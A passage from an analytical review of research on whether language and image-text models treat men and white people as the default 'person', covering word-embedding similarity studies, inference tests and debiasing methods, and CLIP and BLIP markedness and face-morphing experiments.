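| 30 words for people | 0.47 | 0.67 |
| 538 common traits | 0.29 | 0.26 |
| 178 traits from research on stereotypes | 0.19 | 0.28 |
| 252 verbs | 0.26 | 0.40 |

An obvious explanation is that English speakers have long used "he" and "man" for people in general. The supplement to *Based on billions of words on the internet, PEOPLE = MEN* tests this by removing "he", "him", "man" and related forms, along with their female counterparts. The gap for words meaning people fell only slightly with fastText, to 0.43, and rose to 0.76 with GloVe. However, the list still included "men" and "guys", and many speakers use "guys" for mixed groups. Removing words one at a time gave similar results, but that doesn't show what would happen if "men" and "guys" were both removed.

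Another possible explanation is that the web has more text about men. Bailey and colleagues ranked all the gendered words by frequency and found no significant difference between the words for men and the words for women. This check gives "he" and "laddie" equal weight, so it can't rule out that the crawl mentions men more often overall. Bailey and colleagues also argue that frequency alone wouldn't explain the result, because rarer words have noisier embeddings but the noise wouldn't consistently move them away from "person".

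Another possible cause of the gap is that men write more of the web than women do. But the gap was about the same size in embeddings trained on biomedical research and clinical notes, where men presumably wrote an even larger share. Bailey and her colleagues take this as evidence that male authorship is not the only cause. This evidence is modest because medical writing also differs from web text in subject matter.

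The published checks leave out a more important comparison, with words unrelated to people. If the words for men were closer than the words for women to English vocabulary in general, "table" and "because" would show the same gap as "person". Bailey and her colleagues shuffled the gendered words between the two lists 10,000 times and found that the gap is very unlikely to be chance, but this doesn't establish that it is specific to words for people.

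### Lopsided stereotypes

Three raters classified the 538 traits by gender stereotype and agreed on 145, such as "compassionate" for women and "brave" for men. The other two lists came with classifications from earlier research. The results for traits and verbs were less expected, since only the words for women showed a clear preference, which was for the female-typed items. If stereotypes were symmetrical, the words for men would be closer to the male-typed items by the same amount. The table gives the fastText results as differences in cosine similarity, where positive numbers mean closer to the female-typed items.

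| List | Words for women | Words for men |
|---|---|---|
| 145 traits | 0.016 | −0.003 |
| 178 traits | 0.014 | −0.002 |
| 252 verbs | 0.022 | 0.008 |

None of the three figures for men differs significantly from zero. Bailey and her colleagues had predicted this, reasoning that if "man" also means "person", people will write about men in connection with any trait a person can have, but will use "woman" mainly with the traits that distinguish women.

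Bailey later developed the idea with Rachel Leshin in *People think of women as one thing, men as many* (2026), an opinion piece without new data. Guilbeault and Desikan (2026) summarize the argument in *The Male Abstraction Bias in Internet Culture and Large Language Models*. They write that unless something makes gender explicit, people represent women specifically as women but men as generic people, and therefore associate men with a wider variety of things and attributes. This differs from stereotyping women and men as opposites.

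The figures also fit a more ordinary explanation, in which stereotypes are symmetrical and female-typed words are closer to all words for people, whatever their gender. If s is the strength of the stereotype and b is this general closeness, words for women would lean toward the female-typed items by b + s, and words for men by b − s. For the 145 traits, s = 0.0095 and b = 0.0065 reproduce both figures exactly. On this explanation, the words for men look neutral because the two effects nearly cancel.

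The verb results give this reading some support. In the GloVe replication, words for men were significantly closer to the female-typed verbs than to the male-typed ones, by about 0.02, compared with 0.04 for words for women. If words for men stand for people in general, they should be closer to the female-typed verbs only if words for people in general are too. That is plausible, because the female-typed verbs include "smile", "kiss" and "marry", while the male-typed verbs include "duplicate", "exempt" and "depose", and it is often institutions that exempt and depose. Measuring how close each list is to neutral words like "someone" would give b directly and help decide between the two accounts.

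WEAT can't detect this asymmetry, because it subtracts one lean from the other, which leaves 2s and removes b. When Bailey and her colleagues ran it on the same data, it showed ordinary gender stereotyping (d between 0.57 and 0.67 with fastText) but not the asymmetry.

### Race and gender together

First names often indicate both gender and race, while "woman" and "man" indicate only gender. In *Intersectional Male-Centric and White-Centric Biases in Collective Concepts* (2024), Bailey, Williams, Poddar and Cimpian used 4,061 names from mortgage applications in the United States and Canada, where applicants had stated their own race. They measured how much closer each name was to the words for people than to the words for its own gender, and compared men's names with women's.

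Men's names leaned more toward "person" than women's names did in all three groups the researchers analyzed. The difference was slightly larger for Hispanic names than for white names and much smaller for Asian names, though a supplementary analysis found the smaller difference only for East Asian names. This test combines two effects, and measuring them separately showed that both contributed. Men's names were closer than women's names to words for people, and women's names were closer to words for women than men's names were to words for men.

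The main analysis has no Black names because, in the training text, Black applicants' names were not clearly associated with Black people more than with white people, so their embeddings couldn't represent the group. The study therefore can't show whether "person" is closer to Black men than to Black women, which is one of the most interesting comparisons given the research on men as the default within racial groups.

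Bailey and her colleagues also report white-centric biases, as a secondary and preliminary finding. But the crawl contains pages in many languages, and a Spanish or Chinese name will often occur in text that isn't English. That alone could put it further from the English word "person". This problem affects men's and women's names from the same group alike, so the gender results are more reliable.

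Human attitudes only partly follow the same order. In *Multi-region investigation of 'man' as default in attitudes*, attitudes toward East Asian people were no more closely related to attitudes toward East Asian men than to attitudes toward East Asian women, which agrees with the weaker effect for East Asian names. But attitudes toward white people were more closely related to attitudes toward white women than to attitudes toward white men, whereas the embeddings put white men closer to "person".

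Northwestern University's *Kellogg study suggests that some intersectional groups are more represented than others* (2024) describes a separate study of internet text, in which white men were linked more than Black women to traits such as "intellectual" and "powerful". The researchers see a male- and white-centric bias in how often such traits occur. Because the study compares groups with each other and not with "person", it is better evidence of stereotypes than of a default.

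### Where the two words overlap

A single cosine similarity averages over every sentence that contains a word. *Crossing the Gender Binary* (2026), a study of science fiction and general fiction, looks at individual contexts by hiding a word and recording what a model predicts in its place. When the model replaces "man" with "person", the phrase typically counts or ranks people, as in "the first person who" or "the last person in the world". When it replaces "woman" with "person", the phrase more often sorts people into kinds, as in "the type of person who".

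"Person" can replace either word, but in different constructions. In "the first man who" and "the last man in the world", English has traditionally used "man" to mean anybody. "The type of woman who" describes a kind of woman, so replacing "woman" with "person" changes what is being classified. This fits the idea that "man" can refer to all humans more easily than "woman" can. The study also found that "person" and "people" stayed in the neutral category more reliably than the gendered words did in theirs, so fiction hardly treats "person" as another word for "man".

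### From similarity to implication

Dawkins (2021), in *Marked Attribute Bias in Natural Language Inference*, tested directly whether a model treats "a person" as implying "he" or "she". In natural language inference, a model classifies a first sentence as entailing a second, contradicting it, or neither, which is labelled neutral. Dawkins paired "A person prepared a meal" with "He prepared a meal" and "She prepared a meal". Neutral is correct for both, because the first sentence doesn't give the person's gender. The model gave entailment a probability of 0.929 for "he" and 0.238 for "she".

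To see whether this was systematic, Dawkins combined 27 verbs and 184 objects into 1,968 sentences about "a person". Each had eight possible continuations, with "he", "she", "man", "woman", "guy", "girl", "gentleman" or "lady" as the subject, which makes 15,744 pairs. If N, E and C are the probabilities of neutral, entailment and contradiction, a perfect model would give (1, 0, 0) every time. The error on one pair is the distance from that answer,

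√((1 − N)² + E² + C²)

and the error on the test is the average over all pairs. It can range from 0 to about 1.41. In the example about the meal, it is 1.33 for "he" and 0.40 for "she".

A second measure is the distance between the average prediction for the male words and the average for the female words. It can be zero even if every answer is wrong, as long as the model is wrong in the same way for both genders.

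Dawkins also tested embeddings that other researchers had modified to reduce gender bias. The table shows the original GloVe embeddings and four of the modified versions. In the entailment columns, the male figure comes first.

| Embeddings | Entailment, nouns | Error, nouns | Entailment, "he" / "she" | Error, pronouns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 0.20 / 0.04 | 0.182 | 0.88 / 0.31 | 0.865 |
| Hard Debias | 0.13 / 0.05 | 0.155 | 0.67 / 0.43 | 0.813 |
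| Gender-Neutral GloVe, gender component removed | 0.13 / 0.04 | 0.149 | 0.83 / 0.54 | 0.990 |
| Gender-Preserving | 0.35 / 0.07 | 0.336 | 0.73 / 0.30 | 0.758 |
| Iterative Nullspace Projection | 0.15 / 0.06 | 0.167 | 0.87 / 0.87 | 1.244 |

The results for nouns and pronouns differ greatly. With the original embeddings, the model gave the male nouns an average probability of 0.78 for neutral, so it usually didn't predict that "person" entails "man". Dawkins's summary, that "person" implies male, is true of "he" but too strong for "man". Entailment was still about five times as probable for the male nouns as for the female ones.

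Part of the effect for pronouns is probably unrelated to a default. After "A person prepared a meal", a reader may take "he" or "she" to refer back to that same person, which makes the second sentence look like a repetition of the first. This would explain why "she" gets 0.31 while the female nouns get only 0.04. It can't explain why "he" gets so much more than "she", but the older use of "he" for a person of any gender might.

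### Attempts at a correction

Iterative Nullspace Projection, which removes the information a classifier could use to tell gendered words apart, made the values for "he" and "she" nearly equal by raising "she" to 0.87 rather than lowering "he". As a result, the model made the wrong inference about both genders. Hard Debias, which removes a single "gender direction" from words that should be neutral, helped a little. The Gender-Preserving method made the error for nouns considerably worse.

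A good correction has to stop the difference between "man" and "person" from favoring one gender without removing it, because the model needs that difference to tell that a person need not be a man. Dawkins tested whether five existing measures of embedding bias could predict the error across 16 sets of embeddings. The best correlation was 0.43, and three of the five were below 0.2. None of the five measured the difference in similarity that Bailey and her colleagues studied, so these results don't show whether a model that places "person" closer to "man" also draws the inference more often.

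Dawkins then proposed a new measure and a correction based on it. The method takes 100 female and 100 male first names, calculates the difference between every female and every male name, and finds the four directions that account for most of the variation in those differences. It then shrinks each word's component along each direction:

new embedding = old embedding − Σ aᵢ⟨gᵢ, w⟩gᵢ

Here w is the old embedding, gᵢ is one of the four directions, ⟨gᵢ, w⟩ is the word's component along it, and aᵢ is the share of the variation that the direction explains. If a word has a component of 0.5 along a direction with a share of 0.4, the correction reduces the component to 0.3, whereas earlier methods would have removed it entirely.

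For the version of Gender-Neutral GloVe in the table, the correction lowered the error from 0.149 to 0.111 and the distance between the genders from 0.115 to 0.087. Removing the four components completely left the error at 0.150, so removing them only partially seems to matter. The new measure also correlated better with the error, at 0.67, but this figure is somewhat inflated because Dawkins chose four directions after seeing that they gave a good correlation on these same embeddings. The starting error of 0.149 is for nouns, and the same embeddings had a much larger starting error of 0.990 for pronouns.

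Occupations were easier to correct. Dawkins replaced the gendered words with 32 stereotyped jobs, so the model had to judge, for instance, whether "a person" who prepared a meal was a doctor or a nurse. Entailment averaged 0.34 for stereotypically male jobs and 0.17 for stereotypically female ones. Iterative Nullspace Projection reduced the difference until it was no longer statistically significant. Removing gender information can leave the rest of the meaning of "nurse" intact, but it removes most of the meaning of "woman".

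These results come from small models of a kind that developers have since abandoned. Dawkins used a 2016 design with a reported 10,000 or so parameters on top of fixed word embeddings. The model learned inference from SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs whose first sentences come from the captions of Flickr30K, the photograph collection that van Miltenburg examined. Dawkins changed the embeddings but not the SNLI examples, so some of the tilt may come from those examples.

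More recent inference tests have mostly looked at occupations. *Evaluating Gender Bias of Pre-trained Language Models in Natural Language Inference* (2023) introduced a measure that uses all three answers, because a model can fail to answer "neutral" out of either bias or general incompetence. The measure was needed for the Chinese models in the study, which made more unbiased mistakes than biased ones. Dawkins's error measure doesn't separate bias from incompetence, although comparing the male and female figures partly does.

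Newer training data may not remove the problem. Language models now write inference examples, and *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text* (2025) found gendered word associations in such datasets, with words like "football" and "business" unusually common in the second sentence when the first was about women. The associations for race seemed weaker. A current chatbot would probably answer correctly if asked whether a person must be a man, but a correct answer wouldn't show whether it still treats "person" as "man" by default.

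### Abstract words are more male

Guilbeault and Desikan measured the gender associations of about 103,000 English words and phrases, not only words for people, in 12 models ranging from word2vec and GloVe to recent embedding models from OpenAI and Qwen. Human raters had scored each term from 1 (abstract) to 5 (concrete). For every model, Guilbeault and Desikan averaged the differences between the two words' vectors in five pairs, such as "man" and "woman", to get a direction from female to male. They then calculated each term's cosine similarity to that direction.

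More abstract terms were more male in all 12 models. The correlation between maleness and concreteness ranged from −0.233 to −0.066 and averaged −0.174, a weak effect that accounts for about 3% of the variation. The most feminine tenth of the terms had an average concreteness of 3.42, and the most masculine tenth 2.83. Among terms for communication, "crying" and "whisper" were concrete and female, while "justify" and "vindicate" were abstract and male.

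The pattern was weaker for single words (−0.085) than for phrases (−0.252). Word frequency, length and part of speech accounted for about half of the association in phrases. The pattern also appeared in Dutch, Estonian, Mandarin and Persian. Some research on people conflicts with this pattern. A study whose abstract appears in National Affairs' *Which stereotype* found that people associated abstract concepts with women in Implicit Association Tests, and pictured abstract nouns with feminine grammatical gender as female.

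A tendency to associate imperceptible things with men gives no reason to expect that an unspecified person is male. "Person" is more abstract than "woman" in the sense that it is more general, but the raters judged whether something can be perceived. "Animal" is general and concrete, because anyone can see an animal, while "string theory" is specific and abstract. "Person", like "animal", is general and concrete. The pattern also held when Guilbeault and Desikan left out all nouns for people. In Bailey and Leshin's terms, "women are concrete, men are abstract" is a pair of opposite stereotypes, which is a different kind of asymmetry from a default.

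The results supply some of the comparison words that the earlier study of similarity lacked. Verbs were 0.18 standard deviations more male than the average word, even though most verbs have no particular connection with the concept of a person. The finding that 252 verbs about people are closer to "man" may therefore reflect a tendency of verbs in general. The findings for traits are safer, since adjectives were abstract but not especially male.

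Guilbeault and Desikan also analyzed free associations, in which people and models give the first words they associate with a cue. More abstract cues led to more male-coded answers from people (an average correlation with concreteness of −0.18) and from Llama 3, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Mistral (−0.22, −0.18 and −0.14). This adds less evidence than it seems to, because abstract cues tend to produce abstract answers, and the method already scores abstract words as more male.

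### One thing or many

Guilbeault and Desikan used pictures to test Bailey and Leshin's account. They collected about 11 million Google Images results for some 40,000 English words and had a vision-language model list the objects and faces in each image. Two-thirds of the faces were male. People appeared in 12.8% of the images for the most abstract quarter of the words, compared with 10.1% for the most concrete quarter. If images for abstract words show people more often and most people in pictures are men, abstract words will tend to acquire male associations.

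Among words whose results contained faces, the correlation between concreteness and the share of male faces was only −0.07. A stronger figure of −0.22 includes words with no faces, which the analysis counts as 0% male. This exaggerates the link because concrete words return fewer faces.

To test whether men are "many things", the researchers counted the different objects in the results for each word, adjusting for the number of images. Words with more male associations had a wider range of objects, with a correlation of 0.10 when maleness was measured from faces and 0.09 from text. Abstractness correlated much more strongly with range, at 0.44, and may explain part of the link. By a rough calculation (0.07 × 0.44 ≈ 0.03), it would account for about a third of the 0.10.

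The remaining effect is in the direction that Bailey and Leshin predict, but it is tiny, and it doesn't concern descriptions of men and women themselves, which are the subject of their account. A search for "justify" may return varied pictures without revealing anything about how people represent men. The closest test would start with pictures of people and check which ones a model describes simply as "a person".

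## Which people an image-text model labels simply "a person"

In 2022, Wolfe and Caliskan tested whether CLIP matched each photograph of a face better to "a photo of a person" or to a caption that also gave the person's race, gender or age.

### How the test works

The photographs came from FairFace, a collection with nearly equal numbers of people from seven racial or ethnic groups. Crowd workers assigned each of the 86,744 images to one of those groups, one of two genders and one of nine age ranges based on how the person looked, so the labels may not match how the people describe themselves.

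Wolfe and Caliskan used CLIP to turn each photograph into an embedding, along with the caption "a photo of a person" and 18 captions that included a label. Seven of these named a race or ethnicity ("a photo of a Black person"), two named a gender ("a photo of a female person"), and nine gave an age range ("a photo of a person between 30 and 39 years old"). They calculated the cosine similarity between each photograph and each caption. A photograph counted as unmarked for race if it was more similar to "a photo of a person" than to any of the seven race captions. They made the same comparison separately for gender and for age.

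A photograph counted as marked even if the label CLIP ranked first was wrong, such as "Latino" for a white man. A group's unmarked rate is the share of its photographs for which CLIP ranked "a photo of a person" first. Wolfe and Caliskan randomly dropped images until the groups they were comparing were the same size, and averaged the results over 10,000 such draws.

### Who goes without a label

CLIP left out race for almost half of the white people but for hardly anyone in five of the other six groups. The table's last column gives a second measure, explained below.

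| Group | Unmarked rate for race | Self-similarity |
|---|---|---|
| White | 47.9% | 0.573 |
| Latino or Hispanic | 5% or less | 0.589 |
| Middle Eastern | just under 17% | 0.594 |
| Black | 5% or less | 0.604 |
| East Asian | under 1.5% | 0.623 |
| Southeast Asian | under 1.5% | 0.623 |
| Indian | under 1.5% | 0.626 |

The unmarked rate for gender was 26.7% for men and 15.2% for women. The difference is in the expected direction, but CLIP ranked a gender label above "a person" for almost three out of four men. If it had ranked the captions at random, "a person" would have come above both gender labels a third of the time, so the rates for both men and women are below chance. With seven race labels, chance is 12.5%, and the rate for white people is far above it. The rates for race, gender and age are not directly comparable because the number of competing labels differs.

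For age, the unmarked category was roughly 20 to 59. CLIP labeled 48.4% of people in their twenties "a person", along with 57.9% in their thirties, 56.1% in their forties and 39.2% in their fifties. The rate was 6.7% for people over 70 and below 1% for children under 10. Hardly anyone captions a picture "a person between 30 and 39 years old", so the awkward wording of that alternative may have raised the rates for adults.

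Age and gender also interact. CLIP left 47.4% of men in their fifties unmarked for age, but only 25.3% of women in the same age group. Among teenagers, it left more girls (20.7%) than boys (12.3%) unmarked for age. It gave a gender label to 91.5% of women in their thirties, but left 59.0% of boys and 38.1% of girls aged 3 to 9 unmarked for gender.

Wolfe and Caliskan also compared white men with Black women, expecting the differences by race and gender to add up, and they mostly did. At every age, CLIP left out race for at least 40% of white men but fewer than 15% of Black women. For people in their fifties, it left out age for 60.8% of white men and 20.2% of Black women. But from age 50 on, it left out gender more often for Black women than for white men.

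That exception doesn't fit easily with the idea that CLIP's typical person is a white man. One possible explanation is that CLIP is less certain about the gender of older Black women, so neither gender label scores especially high and "a person" more easily scores highest. The same could be true of small children. If so, a high unmarked rate can mean either that a trait is ordinary or that it is hard for CLIP to detect.

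### How alike a group's pictures look to CLIP

Self-similarity is the average cosine similarity between all pairs of images of one group. For a group G with n images, it is

s(G) = 1/(n² − n) × Σ cos(i, j)

where the sum covers every ordered pair of different images. Three images whose pairs have similarities of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7 have a self-similarity of 0.6. Wolfe and Caliskan reasoned that if CLIP pays attention to something a group has in common, such as old age, the group's images will cluster together. A low value would then suggest that CLIP pays little attention to what the members share.

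White people had the lowest self-similarity of the seven racial groups. Self-similarity was 0.566 for men and 0.592 for women, and the gap widened with age, from 0.036 for people in their forties to 0.071 for those over 70. It was 0.573 to 0.575 for people between 20 and 59, and 0.692 for children under 3. Wolfe and Caliskan also split the images into 126 groups by race, gender and age. The ten least self-similar groups were all male, and six of them were white. The ten most self-similar groups were all under 10 or over 70.

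The two measures often give different results. Latino people rank second, after white people, for low self-similarity in the table, but CLIP almost always gives them a race label. Black men in their twenties, thirties and fifties are among the ten least self-similar groups, although at most 5% of Black people are unmarked for race. Black boys under 10, by contrast, make up the two most self-similar groups.

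A more basic problem is that people in some groups may look more alike than people in others. Babies resemble each other more than adults do, and white people vary more in hair color than most other groups. The backgrounds and poses of the photographs could matter too. Comparing these values with those from a vision network trained without captions would help show how much comes from language. The unmarked rate is closer to what "default" means here, because it concerns the choice between naming a category and leaving it out.

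### The same test on other faces

*Social perception of faces in a vision-language model* (Hausladen, Knott and colleagues, 2024) repeated the test with photographs of adults from two collections, FairFace and UTKFace, and with CausalFace, a set of 18,000 artificial adult faces. Earlier researchers had made the artificial faces by producing six versions of each of 100 starting faces, covering Asian, Black and white men and women, and then varying age, smile, lighting and pose one at a time. The faces in different groups therefore look as alike as possible except in race and gender.

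Hausladen and her colleagues use "markedness" to mean the percentage of images for which CLIP prefers the neutral caption. Their "high markedness" for white faces is therefore a high unmarked rate. The table gives their results as unmarked rates.

| Group | CausalFace | FairFace | UTKFace |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 51.15% | 54.12% | 32.58% |
| Black | 1.00% | 3.92% | 2.89% |
| Asian | 0.05% | 3.88% | 4.07% |
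| Men | 2.90% | 0.00% | 20.84% |
| Women | 6.63% | 0.00% | 11.59% |

The racial difference appears in all three sets. Because it appears in CausalFace, it is unlikely to be caused by differences in pose, expression or lighting, or to depend on how FairFace's workers sorted people into categories.

The result for gender is much less stable. Women have the higher unmarked rate in CausalFace, and men have it in UTKFace. In FairFace, both rates are zero, although Wolfe and Caliskan found 26.7% for men and 15.2% for women with photographs from the same collection and the same version of CLIP. Wolfe and Caliskan required "a person" to rank above every other label, whereas Hausladen and her colleagues compared it only with the label for the person's own group. That looser test should have raised the unmarked rates. Excluding people under 20 can't explain the zeros either, since Wolfe and Caliskan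 found that 8.5% of women in their thirties were unmarked. Differently worded gender captions or an error might explain them. The claim that CLIP treats men as unmarked has much weaker support than the claim about white people.

### Why a common group loses its label

It is tempting to conclude that CLIP leaves out "white" because caption writers do. But a group's share of the training images can have the same effect. Uesaka, Suzuki and colleagues (2024), in *Weighted Point Set Embedding for Multimodal Contrastive Learning Toward Optimal Similarity Metric*, restate a result about the score that a model like CLIP would learn if training worked perfectly. Up to a constant, it is

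score = ln[p(caption | image) / p(caption)]

This is the logarithm of how much more likely a caption is for one image than for images in general. The formula divides by the caption's overall frequency, so common captions get no advantage.

In the earlier invented example, group A has 70 people and group B has 30. Writers name the group in 2% of captions for people in group A and 50% for people in group B, so 83.6% of all captions are "a person", 1.4% are "A person" and 15% are "B person". If CLIP can detect which group someone belongs to, the ideal scores are as follows.

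| Picture shows | Score of "a person" | Score of the group's label | Label's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone in A | ln(0.98/0.836) = 0.16 | ln(0.02/0.014) = 0.36 | 0.20 |
| Someone in B | ln(0.50/0.836) = −0.51 | ln(0.50/0.15) = 1.20 | 1.72 |

The correct label wins for both groups, so a perfect scorer would have an unmarked rate of zero. Real scores contain errors. Uesaka and colleagues note that training may not reach the ideal scores, and that a similarity between two embeddings may be unable to express them. Small errors will often reverse group A's lead of 0.20 but seldom group B's lead of 1.72. If the errors in the lead follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, "a person" wins for 42% of group A and 4% of group B. These figures are close to CLIP's, but the match is not evidence for the model, because the standard deviation is an arbitrary choice.

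If writers name both groups equally often, the leads become 0.36 and 1.20. With the same errors, "a person" then wins for 36% of group A and 11% of group B. The difference in population alone creates a gap, and writers' omission of group names widens it.

Naming group A less often makes "a person" fit pictures of group A a little better but, in the ideal case, doesn't weaken the group's own label, "A person". The mention rate appears in both the numerator and denominator of the fraction for that label and cancels, so the label's score is always ln(1/share).

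Even that effect almost disappears when mention rates are as low as those in real captions. In COCO, where lighter-skinned people outnumber darker-skinned people by 9.2 to 1, population share gives leads of 0.10 and 2.32. Including the mention rates of 0.03% and 0.54% changes either lead by less than 0.005. So if CLIP's training captions were like COCO's, the large number of white people in the pictures could produce almost all of the racial asymmetry. OpenAI has not released those captions, and web captions may name race more often than COCO's.

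The same calculation suggests a smaller asymmetry for gender. LAION-400M has about six men for every five women, which would give leads of 0.61 for men and 0.79 for women. The direction matches Wolfe and Caliskan's result, and the small gap may help explain why the gender difference disappears so easily.

This illustrative model has only two groups and one label for each. But it shows that white people can have a high unmarked rate even if caption writers didn't treat whiteness as too normal to mention.

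### Which faces fit "a person" best

The test above starts with a face and compares captions. The reverse test starts with the caption "a photo of a person" and compares faces, as an image search does. In the illustrative model, the reverse test detects omission better. "A person" scores 0.16 for group A and −0.51 for group B when writers name B more often, but it scores zero for both when the mention rates are equal, however large the difference in population.

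Hausladen and colleagues made this comparison with CausalFace. Of the six groups, images of Asian women were the most similar to the neutral caption and images of Black men the least. White men and white women were in between.

*Interactive Discovery and Exploration of Visual Bias in Generative Text-to-Image Models* (2025) reports a smaller test on Latino and white faces from FairFace, balanced by age and gender. The two groups' similarity to "person" did not differ significantly, although CLIP treats them very differently when race labels are among the options.

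Neither result shows an advantage for white faces, so a search for "a person" in a balanced collection would not necessarily rank white people first. *Survey of Social Bias in Vision-Language Models* (2023) summarizes Wolfe and Caliskan's work as suggesting that CLIP associates a person with the white race by default. This is a reasonable description of which labels CLIP leaves out, but it goes too far as a description of which faces match "a person".

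### Faces that change race

*Evidence for Hypodescent in Visual Semantic AI* (Wolfe, Banaji and Caliskan, 2022) offers more evidence for a white default. The researchers started with Chicago Face Database portraits of volunteers who had stated their own race. They used an image generator to blend the face of an Asian, Black or Latino person into that of a white person of the same gender in steps of 5%, giving 21 images per series. They made 1,000 series, or 21,000 images, for each of the six combinations of race and gender.

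For every image, the researchers recorded the similarity to "a photo of a person", to the same caption with "white" added, and to the caption with the other person's race added. They then calculated how closely the similarity to each race caption followed the similarity to the "person" caption. Each cell below gives the figure for "white" first, then the one for the other race.

| Series | Correlation with "person" | Standard deviation of similarity |
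|---|---|---|
| Asian to white, women | 0.81 / 0.13 | 0.008 / 0.025 |
| Black to white, women | 0.75 / 0.33 | 0.010 / 0.019 |
| Latina to white, women | 0.82 / 0.21 | 0.008 / 0.013 |
| Asian to white, men | 0.60 / 0.11 | 0.007 / 0.028 |
| Black to white, men | 0.74 / 0.40 | 0.008 / 0.019 |
| Latino to white, men | 0.64 / 0.33 | 0.007 / 0.014 |

The correlation was higher for "white" in every series, and Wolfe and colleagues concluded that white is CLIP's default race. The standard deviations are at least as informative. As a Black man's face turned into a white man's, its similarity to "Black" fell steadily, but its similarity to "white" hardly changed.

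The correlations may largely follow from this. If an image's similarity to a race label is its similarity to "person" plus an independent part that depends on race, the correlation between the two similarities is the standard deviation for "person" divided by that for the label. In the series from Black to white men, "person" had a standard deviation of 0.006, which gives correlations of 0.75 for "white" and 0.32 for "Black", close to the observed 0.74 and 0.40. Across all six series, the same rough calculation gives 0.75 to 0.86 for "white" and 0.21 to 0.46 for the other labels.

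The main finding is that adding "white" to the caption changes little. This could be because CLIP already represents a person as white by default, or because it never properly learned "white" as a word for race.

### A weak label

Several results support the second possibility. OpenAI's evaluation, cited by Wolfe and colleagues, found that CLIP labeled only 58.3% of the white people in FairFace "white", but gave 91.3% of everyone else the expected label. In a comparison of classifiers, *Embedding Arithmetic* (2026) reports that CLIP identified gender perfectly but had difficulty classifying race.

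The color meaning of "white" may partly explain why CLIP labels white people simply "a person", since "a photo of a white person" could match a picture for reasons unrelated to race. But "black" is also a color, and CLIP still prefers "a photo of a Black person" for Black faces. Color therefore can't be the whole explanation unless it interferes more with a racial term that writers rarely use. An ideal model would not penalize a caption for being rare, but a real model has fewer examples from which to learn a rare caption.

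A simple check would be to replace "white" with "Caucasian" or "European". If the unmarked rate for white people then fell sharply, the word "white" would be the cause of the high rate. CLIP's rankings clearly depend on wording, because for the blended faces it ranked "multiracial" below both "mixed race" and "white".

White faces may also be harder to classify, but that alone would not explain their high unmarked rate. When Girrbach and colleagues had two people label faces from LAION-400M, the annotators often disagreed about who was white, Latino or Middle Eastern, yet only white people have a high unmarked rate. Middle Eastern people have the second-highest rate, and the rate for Latino people is 5% or less.

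When a face is ambiguous, unequal population shares can push the larger group's label below "a person". Suppose group A has a population share of 0.7 and group B has 0.3, and a face looks equally likely to belong to either. With equal mention rates, the ideal score is ln(0.5/0.7) = −0.34 for "A person", 0 for "a person" and ln(0.5/0.3) = 0.51 for "B person". A test like that of Hausladen and her colleagues compares "a person" only with the person's own label, so for a member of A, "a person" would win without any error in the scores.

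Dividing by how common each label is would push ambiguous faces toward the minority label. This might also explain the main subject of the morphing study, hypodescent, which is the practice of assigning people of mixed ancestry to the minority group. When faces were halfway between the two originals, CLIP preferred the minority label for 89.1% of the Asian-white women, 75.8% of the Latina-white women and 69.7% of the Black-white women. The effect was weak or absent for men, at 53.8% for Black-white faces, 47.2% for Asian-white faces and 45.2% for Latino-white faces. Population share by race doesn't explain this large difference between women and men.

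### One version of CLIP

The unmarked rates and the morphing results cover three sets of faces but only one model, the ViT-B/32 version of CLIP. It was a sensible choice in 2022, when it accounted for more than 98% of CLIP downloads from a popular software library. Later audits have mostly measured other things. *Biases Propagate in Encoder-based Vision-Language Models* (2025), for instance, examines which social groups models associate with pleasant and unpleasant words, which doesn't show whether a model would leave out a group's label.

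Girrbach and colleagues cite work that found stronger gender and racial skew in an open version of CLIP, which suggests that more data would not necessarily reduce the skew. It is unclear whether newer image-text models such as SigLIP label people simply "a person" at the same rates.

### "American" and "white"

In *American == White in Multimodal Language-and-Image AI*, Wolfe and Caliskan (2022) studied a narrower default by adapting Devos and Banaji's experiments on whom people associate with the word "American". They again used the Chicago Face Database, whose makers recruited all their volunteers in the United States. Besides CLIP, they tested SLIP, which adds a second training task to CLIP's method, and BLIP, which can also answer questions and write captions.

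One test compared how close each group's faces were to words such as "we" and "our" and to words such as "they" and "other". The table gives effect sizes (d). Positive numbers mean that white faces were closer to the "we" words.

| Model | White vs. Asian | White vs. Black | White vs. Latino |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP | 0.51 | 0.34 | 0.65 |
| CLIP | 0.46 | −0.01 | 0.45 |
| SLIP | 0.64 | 0.49 | −0.49 |

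Only the comparison with Asian faces gave the same result in all three models. CLIP showed no difference between white and Black faces, and SLIP placed Latino faces closer to "we" than white faces. White faces were also closer to "someone who is patriotic" in all nine comparisons, and eight of those differences were statistically significant. These are associations between a group and a trait, so they are more like stereotypes than a default.

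Another experiment ranked the portraits by their similarity to "a photo of someone who lives in" each US state. CLIP's top results followed the states' demographics fairly well, accounting for 74% of the variation, but they included fewer white people than expected from the census. One would expect more white people if CLIP pictured every unspecified American as white. However, the portraits contained equal numbers from four groups, which would pull the results toward equal shares.

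BLIP's answers were much more one-sided. Asked "Is this person an American?", it answered yes for 96.7% of white people, 68.5% of Black people, 61.1% of Latino people and 2.8% of Asian people. When asked which state the person lived in, it answered "China" for 53.2% of the Asian volunteers.

BLIP's captions are more direct evidence of who counts as simply a person. Wolfe and Caliskan had BLIP describe each portrait at five settings, which differed in how varied the wording could be. Depending on the setting, it mentioned race for 13% to 37% of Asian people, 2% to 18% of Black people, and no white people. It mentioned race for Latino people only when it misidentified them as Asian or Black, so their captions usually had no racial label, whereas CLIP nearly always assigned them one.

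The difference between writing captions and ranking them may explain this. A model that writes captions follows p(caption | image) and doesn't divide by how common the caption is. *MASS* (2025) explains that such a model can give familiar wording a high score whether or not it matches the picture. In the invented example, a model that wrote captions in proportion to their probability would name each group as often as the writers did. Generated captions are therefore better evidence of learned omission than CLIP's rankings. BLIP mentioned race far more often than people do in COCO, perhaps because every volunteer wore the same grey T-shirt and there was little else to describe.

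In the last experiment, Wolfe and Caliskan connected CLIP to an image generator, which started from one of the portraits and changed it step by step to increase its CLIP similarity to "an American person". To track skin tone, they measured the brightness of a small square on the forehead. At its peak, brightness had risen by 35% for portraits of Black people, 20.4% for Latino people, 15.7% for white people and 13% for Asian people. After about 80 steps the generator began adding American flags and bald eagles, and later a flag or long blonde hair often covered the forehead.

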